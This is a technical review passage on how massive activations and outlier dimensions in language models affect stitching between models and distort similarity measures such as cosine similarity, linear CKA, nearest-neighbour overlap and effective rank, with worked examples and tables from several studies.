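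This doesn't work as easily when the autoencoder normalizes its input. The autoencoder then divides the mapped vector by a different number for each token before applying Wₑ, so a fixed matrix can't absorb the division. Public autoencoders for GPT-2 had this step, and Chen and colleagues trained their own on unnormalized vectors instead. The problem would remain even if no coordinate were unusually large, but large coordinates make it worse because they make the divisor vary more between tokens.

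### Giving every coordinate the same variance

Before fitting, Kotama and colleagues standardized each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. They reversed both steps on the output. Standardizing makes no difference in an exact least-squares fit without a penalty, because P and c can absorb the rescaling. It matters for their nonlinear adapter, in which the same hidden units contribute to all 4,096 outputs.

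It also matters for their affine maps, which they fitted by ridge regression. Ridge regression penalizes large weights, and they set the penalty in proportion to the average squared size of the inputs. With the raw vectors of the 512-token example, a single spike would have almost tripled the penalty on every weight.

Standardizing doesn't fix the imbalance between tokens within a spike coordinate. In a sequence of 112 tokens, the length Kotama and colleagues used, a spike of 2,000 at the first token gives the coordinate a standard deviation of about 188. Standardizing reduces the spike to 10.5 and variation of size 1 at the other tokens to 0.005. A seemingly small error of 0.1 at an ordinary token then becomes 19 on the original scale, enough to turn that token's vector by 16 degrees.

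The two models were Pythia, a transformer, and RWKV, a recurrent model, both with 32 layers. The table compares affine maps with the adapter. The variance explained is an average over five layers. The accuracy is for multiple-choice science questions after a switch at the fifth layer, and guessing would score about 25 percent.

| Direction | Variance explained, affine | Variance explained, adapter | Accuracy, affine | Accuracy, adapter |
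|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWKV into Pythia | 0.487 | 0.558 | 41.9% | 59.6% |
| Pythia into RWKV | 0.535 | 0.576 | 60.2% | 62.2% |

The affine maps explain somewhat less variance than the adapter in both directions, but they lower accuracy substantially only when Pythia receives the vectors. Across four depths and two question sets, replacing the adapter with an affine map from RWKV to Pythia lowered accuracy by 8 to 23 points. In the other direction, the two methods differed by at most 3.4 points.

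Spikes could explain this difference. Pythia models have massive activations, but RWKV may not, because it has no softmax attention and therefore no need for an attention sink. An affine map from RWKV to Pythia would then have to create a spike, while a map in the other direction would only have to remove one. The adapter could create a spike more easily because it is nonlinear.

Kotama and colleagues did not examine large coordinates or the first token, so this remains a conjecture. They also caution that the adapter and the affine maps differ in their training data, objective and penalty. Differences in data can't be the whole explanation. In the Wikipedia test, the affine maps had the advantage of being fitted to the same kind of text, which the adapter had never seen. The affine map did better than the adapter for Pythia into RWKV after the fifth layer, with a perplexity of 21.7 compared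 with 45.0, but it was no better at any depth for RWKV into Pythia.

Reconstruction accuracy was a poor guide to performance in other comparisons too. In switches from RWKV into Pythia, the adapter explained between 55 and 58 percent of the variance whether the switch came after 5, 9, 17 or 25 layers, but accuracy on the science questions fell from 59.6 to 47.0 percent over the same range. In switches from Pythia into RWKV, the adapter explained less of the variance after 5 layers than after 25 (55.2 and 60.8 percent), but accuracy on the questions was higher (62.2 and 59.6 percent).

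The scale used to measure the error may contribute to this. The spike in the 512-token example accounts for 66 percent of the variance in raw vectors, but its coordinate accounts for only one part in 4,096 once the vectors are standardized. A map scored on standardized vectors could therefore miss the spike completely with almost no effect on its score. Neither number measures how much the receiving model depends on the spike.

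Some of the loss arises even without a second model. When Kotama and colleagues passed Pythia's own vectors through the adapter and back into Pythia after the fifth layer, accuracy fell from 65.3 to 62.2 percent on one question set and from 81.0 to 74.8 percent on the other. They also describe an experiment by Zhang and Xin in which a linear map between small Pythia models explained 88 percent of the variance on normalized vectors. Replacing the receiving model's vectors with the mapped ones still harmed tasks that need several reasoning steps, and rescaling each mapped vector to the receiver's usual length did not prevent the harm.

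### Rescaling whole layers or whole vectors

A simpler method is to rescale each layer as a whole. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom et al., 2026) uses a single mean and standard deviation per layer, pooled over all its entries. It builds each target layer from a weighted mixture of source layers and applies the same nonlinear map across layers. The rescaling keeps layers with large activations from dominating the shared map, but large coordinates within a layer keep their relative weight.

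They avoided the first token differently, by fitting only the vector at the last token of each prompt. This suits their purpose of transferring probes and steering vectors. A full stitch needs vectors for every position, including the first, where such a map has never been fitted.

One could also divide each token's vector by its length. Liu and Han (2026) did this in *ICA Lens* before applying independent component analysis, a method for finding directions in which the data are far from a bell curve. They cite massive activations and outlier dimensions as reasons for the rescaling. With a million vectors per layer from GPT-2 small, the analysis met their strict convergence test in 2 of 12 layers without rescaling and in 8 with it. With 100,000 vectors per layer, it met the test in 7 layers with or without rescaling.

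Liu and Han were not fitting a map between models, so this is only evidence by analogy that very long vectors can disrupt such a fit. A stitch would also have to restore the length afterwards, which would require a separate estimate of the target's length at each token.

The next table compares these methods on two versions of the 512-token example. In the first, the only large entry is the spike of 2,000. The second has no spike, but one coordinate is 20 at half of the tokens and −20 at the other half. Each number is the share of the total squared size that comes from the large values.

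| Preparation | Spike at the first token | Outlier dimension |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 8.9% |
| One standard deviation for the whole layer | 66% | 8.9% |
| Each vector divided by its length | 0.2% | 8.9% |
| Each coordinate given the same variance | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| First token left out | 0% | 8.9% |

Dividing each vector by its length shrinks long vectors the most, so it reduces the weight of a spike but not that of a coordinate that is large at every token. Leaving out the first token has the same limitation. Only standardizing each coordinate reduces both, but restoring the original scale then magnifies errors in the spike coordinate at ordinary tokens. One could also leave out the spike tokens, standardize the remaining data, and supply the spike tokens separately.

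### Keeping the receiving model's own first token

Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, used a small nonlinear network to convert a vector from the middle of one model, taken while it processed a question, into the format of another. In a pilot, this vector replaced the one at the first position of a one-token prompt. According to Cárdenas Piepereit, this destroyed the attention mechanism for the rest of the generated text, because the first position normally holds a very large activation that hardly depends on the content.

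The explanation fits the experiments in which removing the spike from Llama 3 8B eliminated its attention sinks, but the pilot is weak evidence for it. Cárdenas Piepereit gives no figures, and in a one-token prompt the first token is also the last, so the replacement removed the only context the model had. The pilot's text also degenerated into repeated symbols with or without an injected vector, until a repetition penalty prevented it.

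In the main experiment, the prompt was "Answer:", and the converted vector replaced only the last position, so the receiving model kept its own first token. If the transfer worked, the generated text should resemble the original question more closely than it resembled 19 other questions. Cárdenas Piepereit compared this with injecting the vector of a different question, using 30 trials for each pair of models.

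| Models | Correct question retrieved | With the wrong question's vector |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B into Phi-3-mini | 23.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2-0.5B into Mistral-7B | 0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3-mini into Mistral-7B | 0% | 3.3% |

The one success amounts to 7 of 30 trials. Even in those 7, the generated text was usually only related to the question. For example, a question about the square of 9 led to text about the area of a triangle.

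The converted vectors were about equally good for all three pairs, with the nearest of the receiving model's 20 question vectors to the converted vector being the right one in 45 to 50 percent of cases. So a good match between vectors did not ensure an effect on the text. A missing spike at the first token can't explain the failures with Mistral, because that token was left in place. Cárdenas Piepereit suggests several other possible causes, including the choice of layer and the reduced numerical precision, but did not test them.

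Keeping the receiving model's first token takes little computation. One can run that token alone through the receiving model's lower layers, or store its vector in advance if every text begins with the same marker. Either way, the first token has the same spike that the receiving model's own layers would produce, however the map changes the other tokens. This isn't enough for models such as LLaMA2-7B or Mistral-7B, which also have spikes at later tokens. For these models, one would also need to predict which later tokens have spikes and insert the average values.

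Transferring a single direction instead of a whole vector also leaves the receiving model's spikes mostly intact. In their language experiment, Chen and colleagues mapped steering vectors from Gemma 2 2B to the 9B model and changed only the component along the mapped direction. The 9B model responded in German 83 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent with a vector computed in the 9B model itself. For Greek, the figures were 4 and 87 percent. Transfer tended to work better for languages that were more common in web text. A missing spike is unlikely to explain the failure with Greek, so maps between these models must have other weaknesses.

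### Joining two versions of the same model

A stitch between a base model and its fine-tuned version needs no map, because both started from the same weights and use the same coordinates. It can therefore serve as a control for how much harm joining two models does by itself. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) made such stitches with OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B, passing the residual stream unchanged from the lower layers of one version to the upper layers of the other.

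All the joined models produced fluent text. Their perplexity on 40 texts ranged from 8.2 to 9.4 for OLMo 2 and from 6.0 to 6.7 for Apertus.

Laubrock also tested how well the models could tell true statements from false ones, a task on which fine-tuning had made little difference. The score, d′, is zero when a model can't tell them apart and rises as it gets better at doing so. The two Apertus versions scored 1.37 and 1.60, and no joined model was more than 0.02 outside that range. The two OLMo 2 versions scored 1.78 and 1.74, and the largest deviation was 0.08.

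These results suggest that switching models partway through does little harm when the two formats match. The much larger losses in the other studies must come from differences between the models, from the map, or both.

The versions did not match perfectly on every task. Laubrock asked the models whether textbook summaries had been written by a person or an AI. Apertus had a d′ of 0.43 before fine-tuning and −0.04 afterwards. A model with the first 8 fine-tuned layers and 24 base layers scored −0.50, worse than either. It gave the two permitted answers a combined probability of 39 percent, compared with 68 and 83 percent for the original versions. Laubrock notes that the original scores were close to chance, where small disturbances can reorder the texts.

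The stitches also don't isolate the effect of large coordinates. Spikes in Qwen2.5 barely change during instruction tuning, so both halves of these joined models were probably adapted to similar spikes. OLMo 2 doesn't normalize the inputs to its blocks, which makes it less sensitive to a single large coordinate than most models.

Pairs like these would be useful for comparing fitting methods. Passing the vectors unchanged between the two versions already works well, so if an affine map were fitted anyway, any additional loss would come from the map. Repeating the fit with and without the first token, and with and without standardization, would show how much the spike damages the fit and which method prevents this.

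### Which losses have a known cause?

In these studies, only the failure in Cárdenas Piepereit's pilot has been attributed to a large activation, and the pilot had no control that could confirm this. No one has traced the losses of Chen and colleagues' joined models, or the difference between directions that Kotama and colleagues found, to large coordinates.

The Gemma results may be a sign that large activations make an affine map less accurate. Gemma had the highest activations in the survey of 24 models, and among Chen and colleagues' stitches, the one from Gemma 2 2B into the 9B model raised the loss most relative to the receiving model alone. Sudakov and colleagues also got consistently worse results for pairs that included Gemma 2 2B. But Chen and colleagues' Gemma stitch was also at a later relative depth than their Pythia and GPT-2 stitches and was fitted on shorter texts. In Sudakov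 and colleagues' experiments, Gemma was the only model of its family, so it was always paired with a model from another developer.

One could test this directly by running the same stitch twice, once with the mapped activation at the first token and once with the receiving model's own. The difference in loss would measure the effect of mapping that token badly. For outlier dimensions, one could replace the mapped values in those coordinates with the receiving model's true values at every token, then compare the improvement with that from replacing the same number of random coordinates. Both tests need only the existing map and an extra run of the receiving model's lower layers. For RWKV into Pythia, the first test would also show whether affine maps do so much worse than the adapter because of a missing spike.

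## How do large coordinates distort measures of similarity?

Most similarity scores multiply or square the entries of the vectors they compare, so a few very large coordinates can decide the result. Spikes at the first token can make two unrelated models look almost identical. Two closely matched models can also look unrelated if their outlier dimensions vary in different ways.

### Cosine similarity

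The cosine similarity of two vectors is their inner product divided by both of their lengths. It is a sum with one term for each coordinate:

cos(u, v) = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ · ‖v‖)

In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) used this sum to measure how much each coordinate contributes. They averaged the terms over 500,000 random pairs of Wikipedia tokens, for every layer of four transformers with 768 coordinates each. For comparison, they included Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word a single fixed vector.

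They also deleted the coordinates that contributed most and checked how well the rest predicted the original cosines. The table's last two columns give the share of the variation between pairs that the remaining coordinates explained.

| Model and layer | Average cosine | From the largest coordinate | From the three largest | Explained without the largest | Explained without the three largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
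| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 97.2% | 82% | 23% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 88.9% | 5% | 5% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 94.5% | 57% | 30% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 12% | 15% |
| Word2Vec | 0.130 | 3.1% | 7.7% | 100% | 99% |

In the last layer of XLNet, coordinate 667 averaged 180, while the other coordinates averaged near zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. Two tokens that had nothing else in common would therefore have a cosine similarity of about 0.99.

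A large coordinate that is nearly constant raises every cosine but doesn't change which pairs are most similar. This is roughly true of the largest coordinate in GPT-2, since the other coordinates still explain 82 percent of the variation. In BERT, a single coordinate largely determines which tokens appear similar.

The large coordinates that distort similarity may matter little to the model's output. When Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed them in the last layer of GPT-2 and XLNet, the predictions hardly changed. The mismatch between the coordinates' effect on similarity and their effect on predictions was smaller in BERT.

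The dominant coordinates often responded to full stops and to the first position in the text. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between two tokens in first position was above 0.99, compared with 0.62 between tokens elsewhere.

Standardizing each coordinate gives all coordinates equal weight. Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether this made cosine similarity more informative by comparing it with human similarity ratings for 4,577 word pairs. Standardizing improved the match in every layer of every model except the early layers of BERT. Before standardizing, the last layers matched the ratings poorly, which earlier researchers had taken as a sign that these layers were specialized for prediction. After standardizing, the last layers matched the ratings about as well as the middle layers or better.

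A constant component can also inflate the measured similarity between two models. Kotama and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.965 between the vectors that their adapter produced from RWKV and from Pythia. About 65 percent of the squared length of these vectors came from a component that was the same at every token, so the correlation would have been about 0.65 even if the rest had been uncorrelated. After they subtracted the constant component, the correlation was 0.901.

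### How spikes create false agreement

Linear CKA subtracts the mean of every coordinate, so a constant component can't inflate the similarity score. Subtracting the mean doesn't remove massive activations, which appear at only a few tokens, so they can still inflate the score.

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, use an equivalent form of the CKA formula that makes the problem easier to see. It splits each model's vectors into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the vectors vary along them:

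CKA = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢμⱼ (uᵢ·vⱼ)² / (√(Σᵢ λᵢ²) · √(Σⱼ μⱼ²))

Here λᵢ is the variance of component i in the first model, and μⱼ is the variance of component j in the second. The unit vector uᵢ lists each token's position along component i, and vⱼ does the same for component j. When one component holds nearly all the variance in each model, the score is approximately (u₁·v₁)², so it depends almost entirely on a single pattern across tokens from each model.

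Suppose two unrelated models of width 4,096 process 50 texts of 512 tokens each. Every coordinate is 1 or −1 at random, except that one coordinate in each model has a spike of 2,000 at the first token of every text. The spikes may be in different coordinates.

The CKA between the two models is 0.9999. In each model, the spike accounts for about 66 percent of the variance, and the rest is spread over thousands of components. Because CKA squares the variances, the spike makes up more than 99.9 percent of the denominator. In both models the spike is high at the 50 first tokens and low everywhere else, so its pattern across tokens is the same.

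Removing the 50 first tokens, which are only 0.2 percent of the data, lowers CKA to 0.14. The score stays above zero because the number of tokens is limited. For n tokens and d random coordinates, the expected score is about d / (n + d), which here is 4,096 / (25,550 + 4,096), or 0.14.

The CKA score isn't zero because its numerator can be written as a sum over all pairs of tokens, including each token paired with itself. Each pair contributes its inner product in one model times its inner product in the other. For two different tokens, these products are as often negative as positive and largely cancel. But a token's inner product with itself is always 4,096 in both models, so the products for self-pairs are all positive and don't cancel. A bias-corrected version of CKA, which Nguyen and colleagues use, leaves out the self-pairs and adjusts for the subtracted means. It gives a score near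 zero here.

Bias correction alone would not remove the effect of the spikes, because the 50 first tokens also have very large inner products with one another. Much smaller spikes would also distort the score. With spikes of 181 instead of 2,000, the uncorrected CKA would be 0.54.

### How large coordinates create false disagreement

Nguyen and colleagues compared every pair of layers within image classifiers and found large blocks of layers that looked almost identical. A small group of images dominated the similarity score in these blocks. Their vectors were much longer than those of the other images and largely determined the first principal component. When the researchers left out the 10 percent of images that dominated most, the blocks disappeared in all three networks they examined. In one of them, leaving out 1 percent was enough.

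The dominant images depended on the random starting weights. They had blue backgrounds in one network and white backgrounds in another with the same design. The layers inside a block therefore looked very similar to one another but very different from the corresponding layers of the other network.

Spike tokens play much the same role in language models, but most models have one in the same place, at the start of the text. Dominant inputs therefore lower the similarity between image networks but can raise it between language models. Spike tokens don't always match, though. LLaMA2-7B has one that LLaMA2-13B lacks.

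The next table extends the example to four pairs of models. In the last row, the outlier dimensions are 20 at a random half of the tokens and −20 at the rest, and the two models' splits are unrelated. The neighbour score uses each token's ten nearest neighbours by cosine similarity.

| Pair of models | Linear CKA | Mutual nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated, with spikes at the same tokens | 1.00 | 0.00 |
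| Unrelated, and one has an equal spike at a second token in each text | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Identical, except that only one has spikes | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Identical, except that each has an outlier dimension of its own | 0.03 | 0.44 |

The neighbour score is robust to spikes because they affect only a few tokens and each token counts equally, but it is less reliable with outlier dimensions. In the last row, all of a token's nearest neighbours in one model come from the half of the tokens with the same sign, while in the other model they come from a different half.

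### A low CKA beside a high linear fit

Linear CKA may have understated the similarity between RWKV and Pythia in Kotama and colleagues' comparison. They measured it on the raw vectors for all 32 × 32 pairs of layers, and the average was 0.05 for layers at the same depth and 0.03 for other pairs. But a linear map fitted to each pair explained 87 percent of the variance for layers at the same depth and 84 percent for other pairs.

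They warn that the second result is too optimistic because they fitted and scored the maps on the same 22,400 tokens. A map with 4,096 inputs can match some of the random variation in its fitting data. On tokens not used for fitting, affine maps explained only about half the variance.

Reusing the data may not explain the whole difference. An ordinary least-squares fit on 22,400 tokens would explain about 18 percent of the variance even if its 4,096 inputs were unrelated to the target. The usual correction for this effect lowers the 87 percent figure only to about 84 percent.

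The two sets of results also differ in scaling, because Kotama and colleagues standardized the coordinates before the second test but not before the first. In one of their 112-token sequences, without standardization, a single spike of 2,000 would account for 90 percent of the total squared size if each token had 4,096 coordinates and all the others were of size 1. A map that predicted only the spike could therefore score close to 0.9.

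If Pythia has spikes and RWKV doesn't, this would explain both the low CKA and the high fit. CKA would be low because only Pythia's variance is concentrated at the first token. The fit would be high because a linear map only needs some signal that identifies the first token.

The pattern across layers is consistent with this explanation. For 26 of RWKV's 32 layers, the most similar Pythia layer by CKA was either the first or the last, where spikes are usually absent or much weaker. Recomputing both scores without the first token would be a simple way to test the explanation.

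### Trained models that look less alike than untrained ones

Cárdenas Piepereit compared the middle layers of Qwen2-0.5B with those of FLAN-T5-base, whose encoder reads text in both directions. As a baseline, he made the same comparison with untrained copies with random weights. The Procrustes score in the table measures how closely one set of vectors matches the other after the best rotation.

| Models | Mutual nearest neighbours | Linear CKA | Procrustes |
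|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.18–0.30 | 0.013–0.015 | 0.11–0.12 |
| Untrained | 0.05–0.06 | 0.81–0.82 | 0.95 |

Training made the models far less alike as measured by CKA and Procrustes, but three to six times more alike as measured by nearest neighbours. Cárdenas Piepereit chose nearest neighbours as the main measure after seeing these results. He attributes the disagreement to a few very large coordinates in the trained models, but he did not test this explanation directly, for example by removing those coordinates and recomputing CKA.

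The spike at Qwen2's first token can't be the cause, because he had left out that position. In an early trial that included it, almost any two words had a cosine similarity close to 1.

The small number of inputs probably explains much of the high score for untrained models. The comparison used 24 pairs of words. If the calculation included all 48 words, unrelated random vectors with the widths of these two models would have a CKA of about 0.95. The Procrustes score has the same weakness. In a space with hundreds of coordinates, 48 random vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another, so a rotation can map one such set almost exactly onto another.

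The low score for trained models fits the outlier explanation. If one direction dominated each model and the two models' directions were unrelated, the expected CKA for 48 words would be about 0.02, close to the measured values. But a dominant direction doesn't have to be a single large coordinate.

Whether the type of architecture predicts similarity also depends on the measure. By CKA, the three models that read only from left to right were more similar to one another (0.16 to 0.42) than to FLAN-T5 (0.11 at most). By nearest neighbours, the two ranges overlapped (0.19 to 0.43 among the three models, and 0.10 to 0.40 with FLAN-T5).

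Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, found that untrained models can look more alike than trained ones, by both CKA and nearest-neighbour overlap. They compared 14 models at the last token of 800 reasoning problems. The average CKA was 0.864 for untrained models and 0.612 for trained ones. The average overlap among the five nearest neighbours was 0.592 for untrained models and 0.435 for trained ones.

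With 800 inputs and a width of 3,584, unrelated random vectors would have a CKA of about 0.82, so the 0.864 is weak evidence of similarity. The neighbour overlap is much stronger evidence, since unrelated models would score only 0.006. Untrained models seem to group the problems in similar ways, perhaps because they respond similarly to repeated words or to the length of the text. Usama and Chang attribute this to the models' shared architecture. So a lower score after training is not always an artifact of large coordinates.

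They also found that CKA between trained models fell from 0.875 in earlier layers to 0.274 in later ones, and they interpret this drop as a difference in reasoning. Outlier dimensions could contribute to the drop, since many models develop a separate set of them in the last layer. The size of the drop is uncertain, because the paper gives a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers in another comparison.

### Effective rank and entropy

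Some measures describe how widely the vectors in a single model are spread, and researchers then compare the results across layers or models. Let pⱼ be the share of the total squared size that lies along the j-th principal direction. The matrix entropy is

H = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ

The entropy is zero if all vectors lie along one line and highest if they are spread evenly over all directions. The effective rank is the exponential of this entropy and is roughly the number of directions in use. The participation ratio, 1 / Σⱼ pⱼ², is a similar count that gives more weight to the directions with the largest pⱼ. Some papers divide both counts by their maximum.

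Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) found in *Layer by Layer* that the entropy drops sharply in the middle layers of models that predict the next token, but changes much less in BERT. They interpret this "compression valley" as a bottleneck where the model keeps useful information and discards noise.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues trace the valley to massive activations. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector, and let R be the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Now project every vector onto the direction of the first one. The first token contributes M, and the others contribute αR, where α is the share of their squared length that lies along this direction. The main principal direction captures at least as much as any other, so

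p₁ ≥ (M + αR) / (M + R)

This limits the entropy. If p is the right-hand side and r is the number of directions available, then

H ≤ −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) + (1 − p) log(r − 1)

For one 512-token text from the earlier example, M is about 4.0 million and R about 2.1 million, which gives p = 0.66. The entropy is then at most 4.0 bits, compared with about 8.9 bits without the spike. The effective rank falls from about 480 to 16 or less, although 511 of the 512 vectors are unchanged.

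In the middle layers of Pythia-410M, the measured entropy almost equalled this limit. Across six models, changes in the length of the first token's vector had an average correlation of −0.9 with changes in entropy.

To test the cause, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prevented the spike in Llama 3 8B. The entropy then stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. (The paper gives these values in bits but labels the plotted entropy as normalized.) So most of the valley in this model comes from one token, and we can infer little from the low entropy about how the model represents the other tokens. But spikes may not explain every valley, since Skean and colleagues also found pronounced changes in the middle layers of Mamba, which has no attention.

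Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, checked whether large coordinates distort effective rank and participation ratio in eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. The coordinate with the highest variance held on average only about 9 percent of the total variance (range 1 to 17 percent). The top five held about 19 percent. When they limited these five to within 3 standard deviations, neither measure's ranking of the models changed.

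This is good evidence that outlier dimensions don't drive the rankings, but it doesn't show whether massive activations do, because the main measurements came from the last layer, where step-down blocks have usually cancelled the spikes. In the middle layers, both measures fell to their lower limit in all eight models, as one would expect if a spike accounted for nearly all the variance.

The Qwen models also had high values in their early layers, while the Llama and Mistral models started near the lower limit. Chakraborty and colleagues treat this as a difference between model families. The position of the step-up block is a simpler explanation, because the spike is fully present after layer 1 in Llama 3 8B but only after layer 5 in Qwen2.5 7B and 14B.

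An outlier dimension with 9 percent of the variance can still distort CKA. In the earlier example of two otherwise identical models, each outlier dimension held 8.9 percent of the variance, and CKA was 0.03. CKA was this low because the rest of the variance was spread over 4,096 directions. If it were spread over only 20, the same outlier dimensions would reduce CKA to 0.84. For Qwen-14B, Chakraborty and colleagues report participation ratios between 0.004 and 0.007 of the maximum, equivalent to roughly 20 to 40 directions of equal variance. The distortion in real last layers may therefore be moderate.

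### What each correction removes and what it may hide

The table applies several corrections to two of the worked examples. CKA should be close to 0 for the unrelated models, which have spikes at their first tokens, and arguably close to 1 for the matched models, which agree in everything except one outlier dimension each.

| Correction | Unrelated models with spikes | Matched models with different outlier dimensions |
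|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Bias correction | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Each coordinate limited to 3 standard deviations | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| Each vector divided by its length | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| First tokens left out | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Each coordinate standardized | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| First tokens left out, coordinates standardized, bias corrected | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Leaving out the first token removes the main spike, but not the spikes that some models have at punctuation or common words. It also hides a difference that matters for stitching, since two models could match at every ordinary token while only one has the spike that its later layers depend on.

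**Dividing each vector by its length** also reduces spikes at later tokens. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025) lists it as an option because a few very long vectors can obscure the structure of the rest in a plot. It also suits pre-norm models because it resembles the normalization at the start of the next block. But it hides differences in length, which determine how much each later update turns the vector.

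Limiting extreme values to a set number of standard deviations works poorly for spikes because the spikes inflate the standard deviation. In the example, a limit of 3 standard deviations still leaves a spike of about 270.

**Standardizing each coordinate** handles both examples, but it gives coordinates that barely vary the same weight as all the others, even if their variation is mostly noise. It also makes the score depend on the choice of coordinates. Rotating a model's residual stream leaves ordinary CKA unchanged, but it mixes a large coordinate into many others, and standardizing can't separate it out again. Two copies of the same model that differ only by a rotation could then score below 1.

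Removing the largest principal components doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, but it requires choosing how many to remove. Timkey and van Schijndel removed seven, following a published rule. This generally improved the match with human ratings, but not in the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2. Removing only one worked better for RoBERTa, while no number helped much in GPT-2. The largest components can also contain real information. In Nguyen and colleagues' image networks, they reflected background colours common in the training data.

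Replacing values with their ranks within each vector limits the influence of any single coordinate. In tests by Timkey and van Schijndel, this improved the match with human ratings in every layer, though often less than standardizing did. However, ranking discards how much larger one value is than another.

Comparing nearest neighbours reduces the effect of spikes. However, *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that the score depends only on which neighbours two models share, so the distances to those neighbours could be very different. Large coordinates can also influence which neighbours a token has. For example, *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) finds neighbours by cosine similarity, which outlier dimensions can dominate.

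Neighbour scores also depend on how many neighbours one counts and how many inputs one compares. If every input counts as a neighbour, the score is always 1. *Back into Plato's Cave* re-examines the claim that language models become more similar to image models as they improve, and finds that this trend weakens when the comparison includes more inputs.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) proposes that different models converge on similar representations, and it provides the original evidence for that claim. The highest neighbour score in its main comparison was 0.16 out of 1. The paper leaves open whether this is strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with large differences still to explain.
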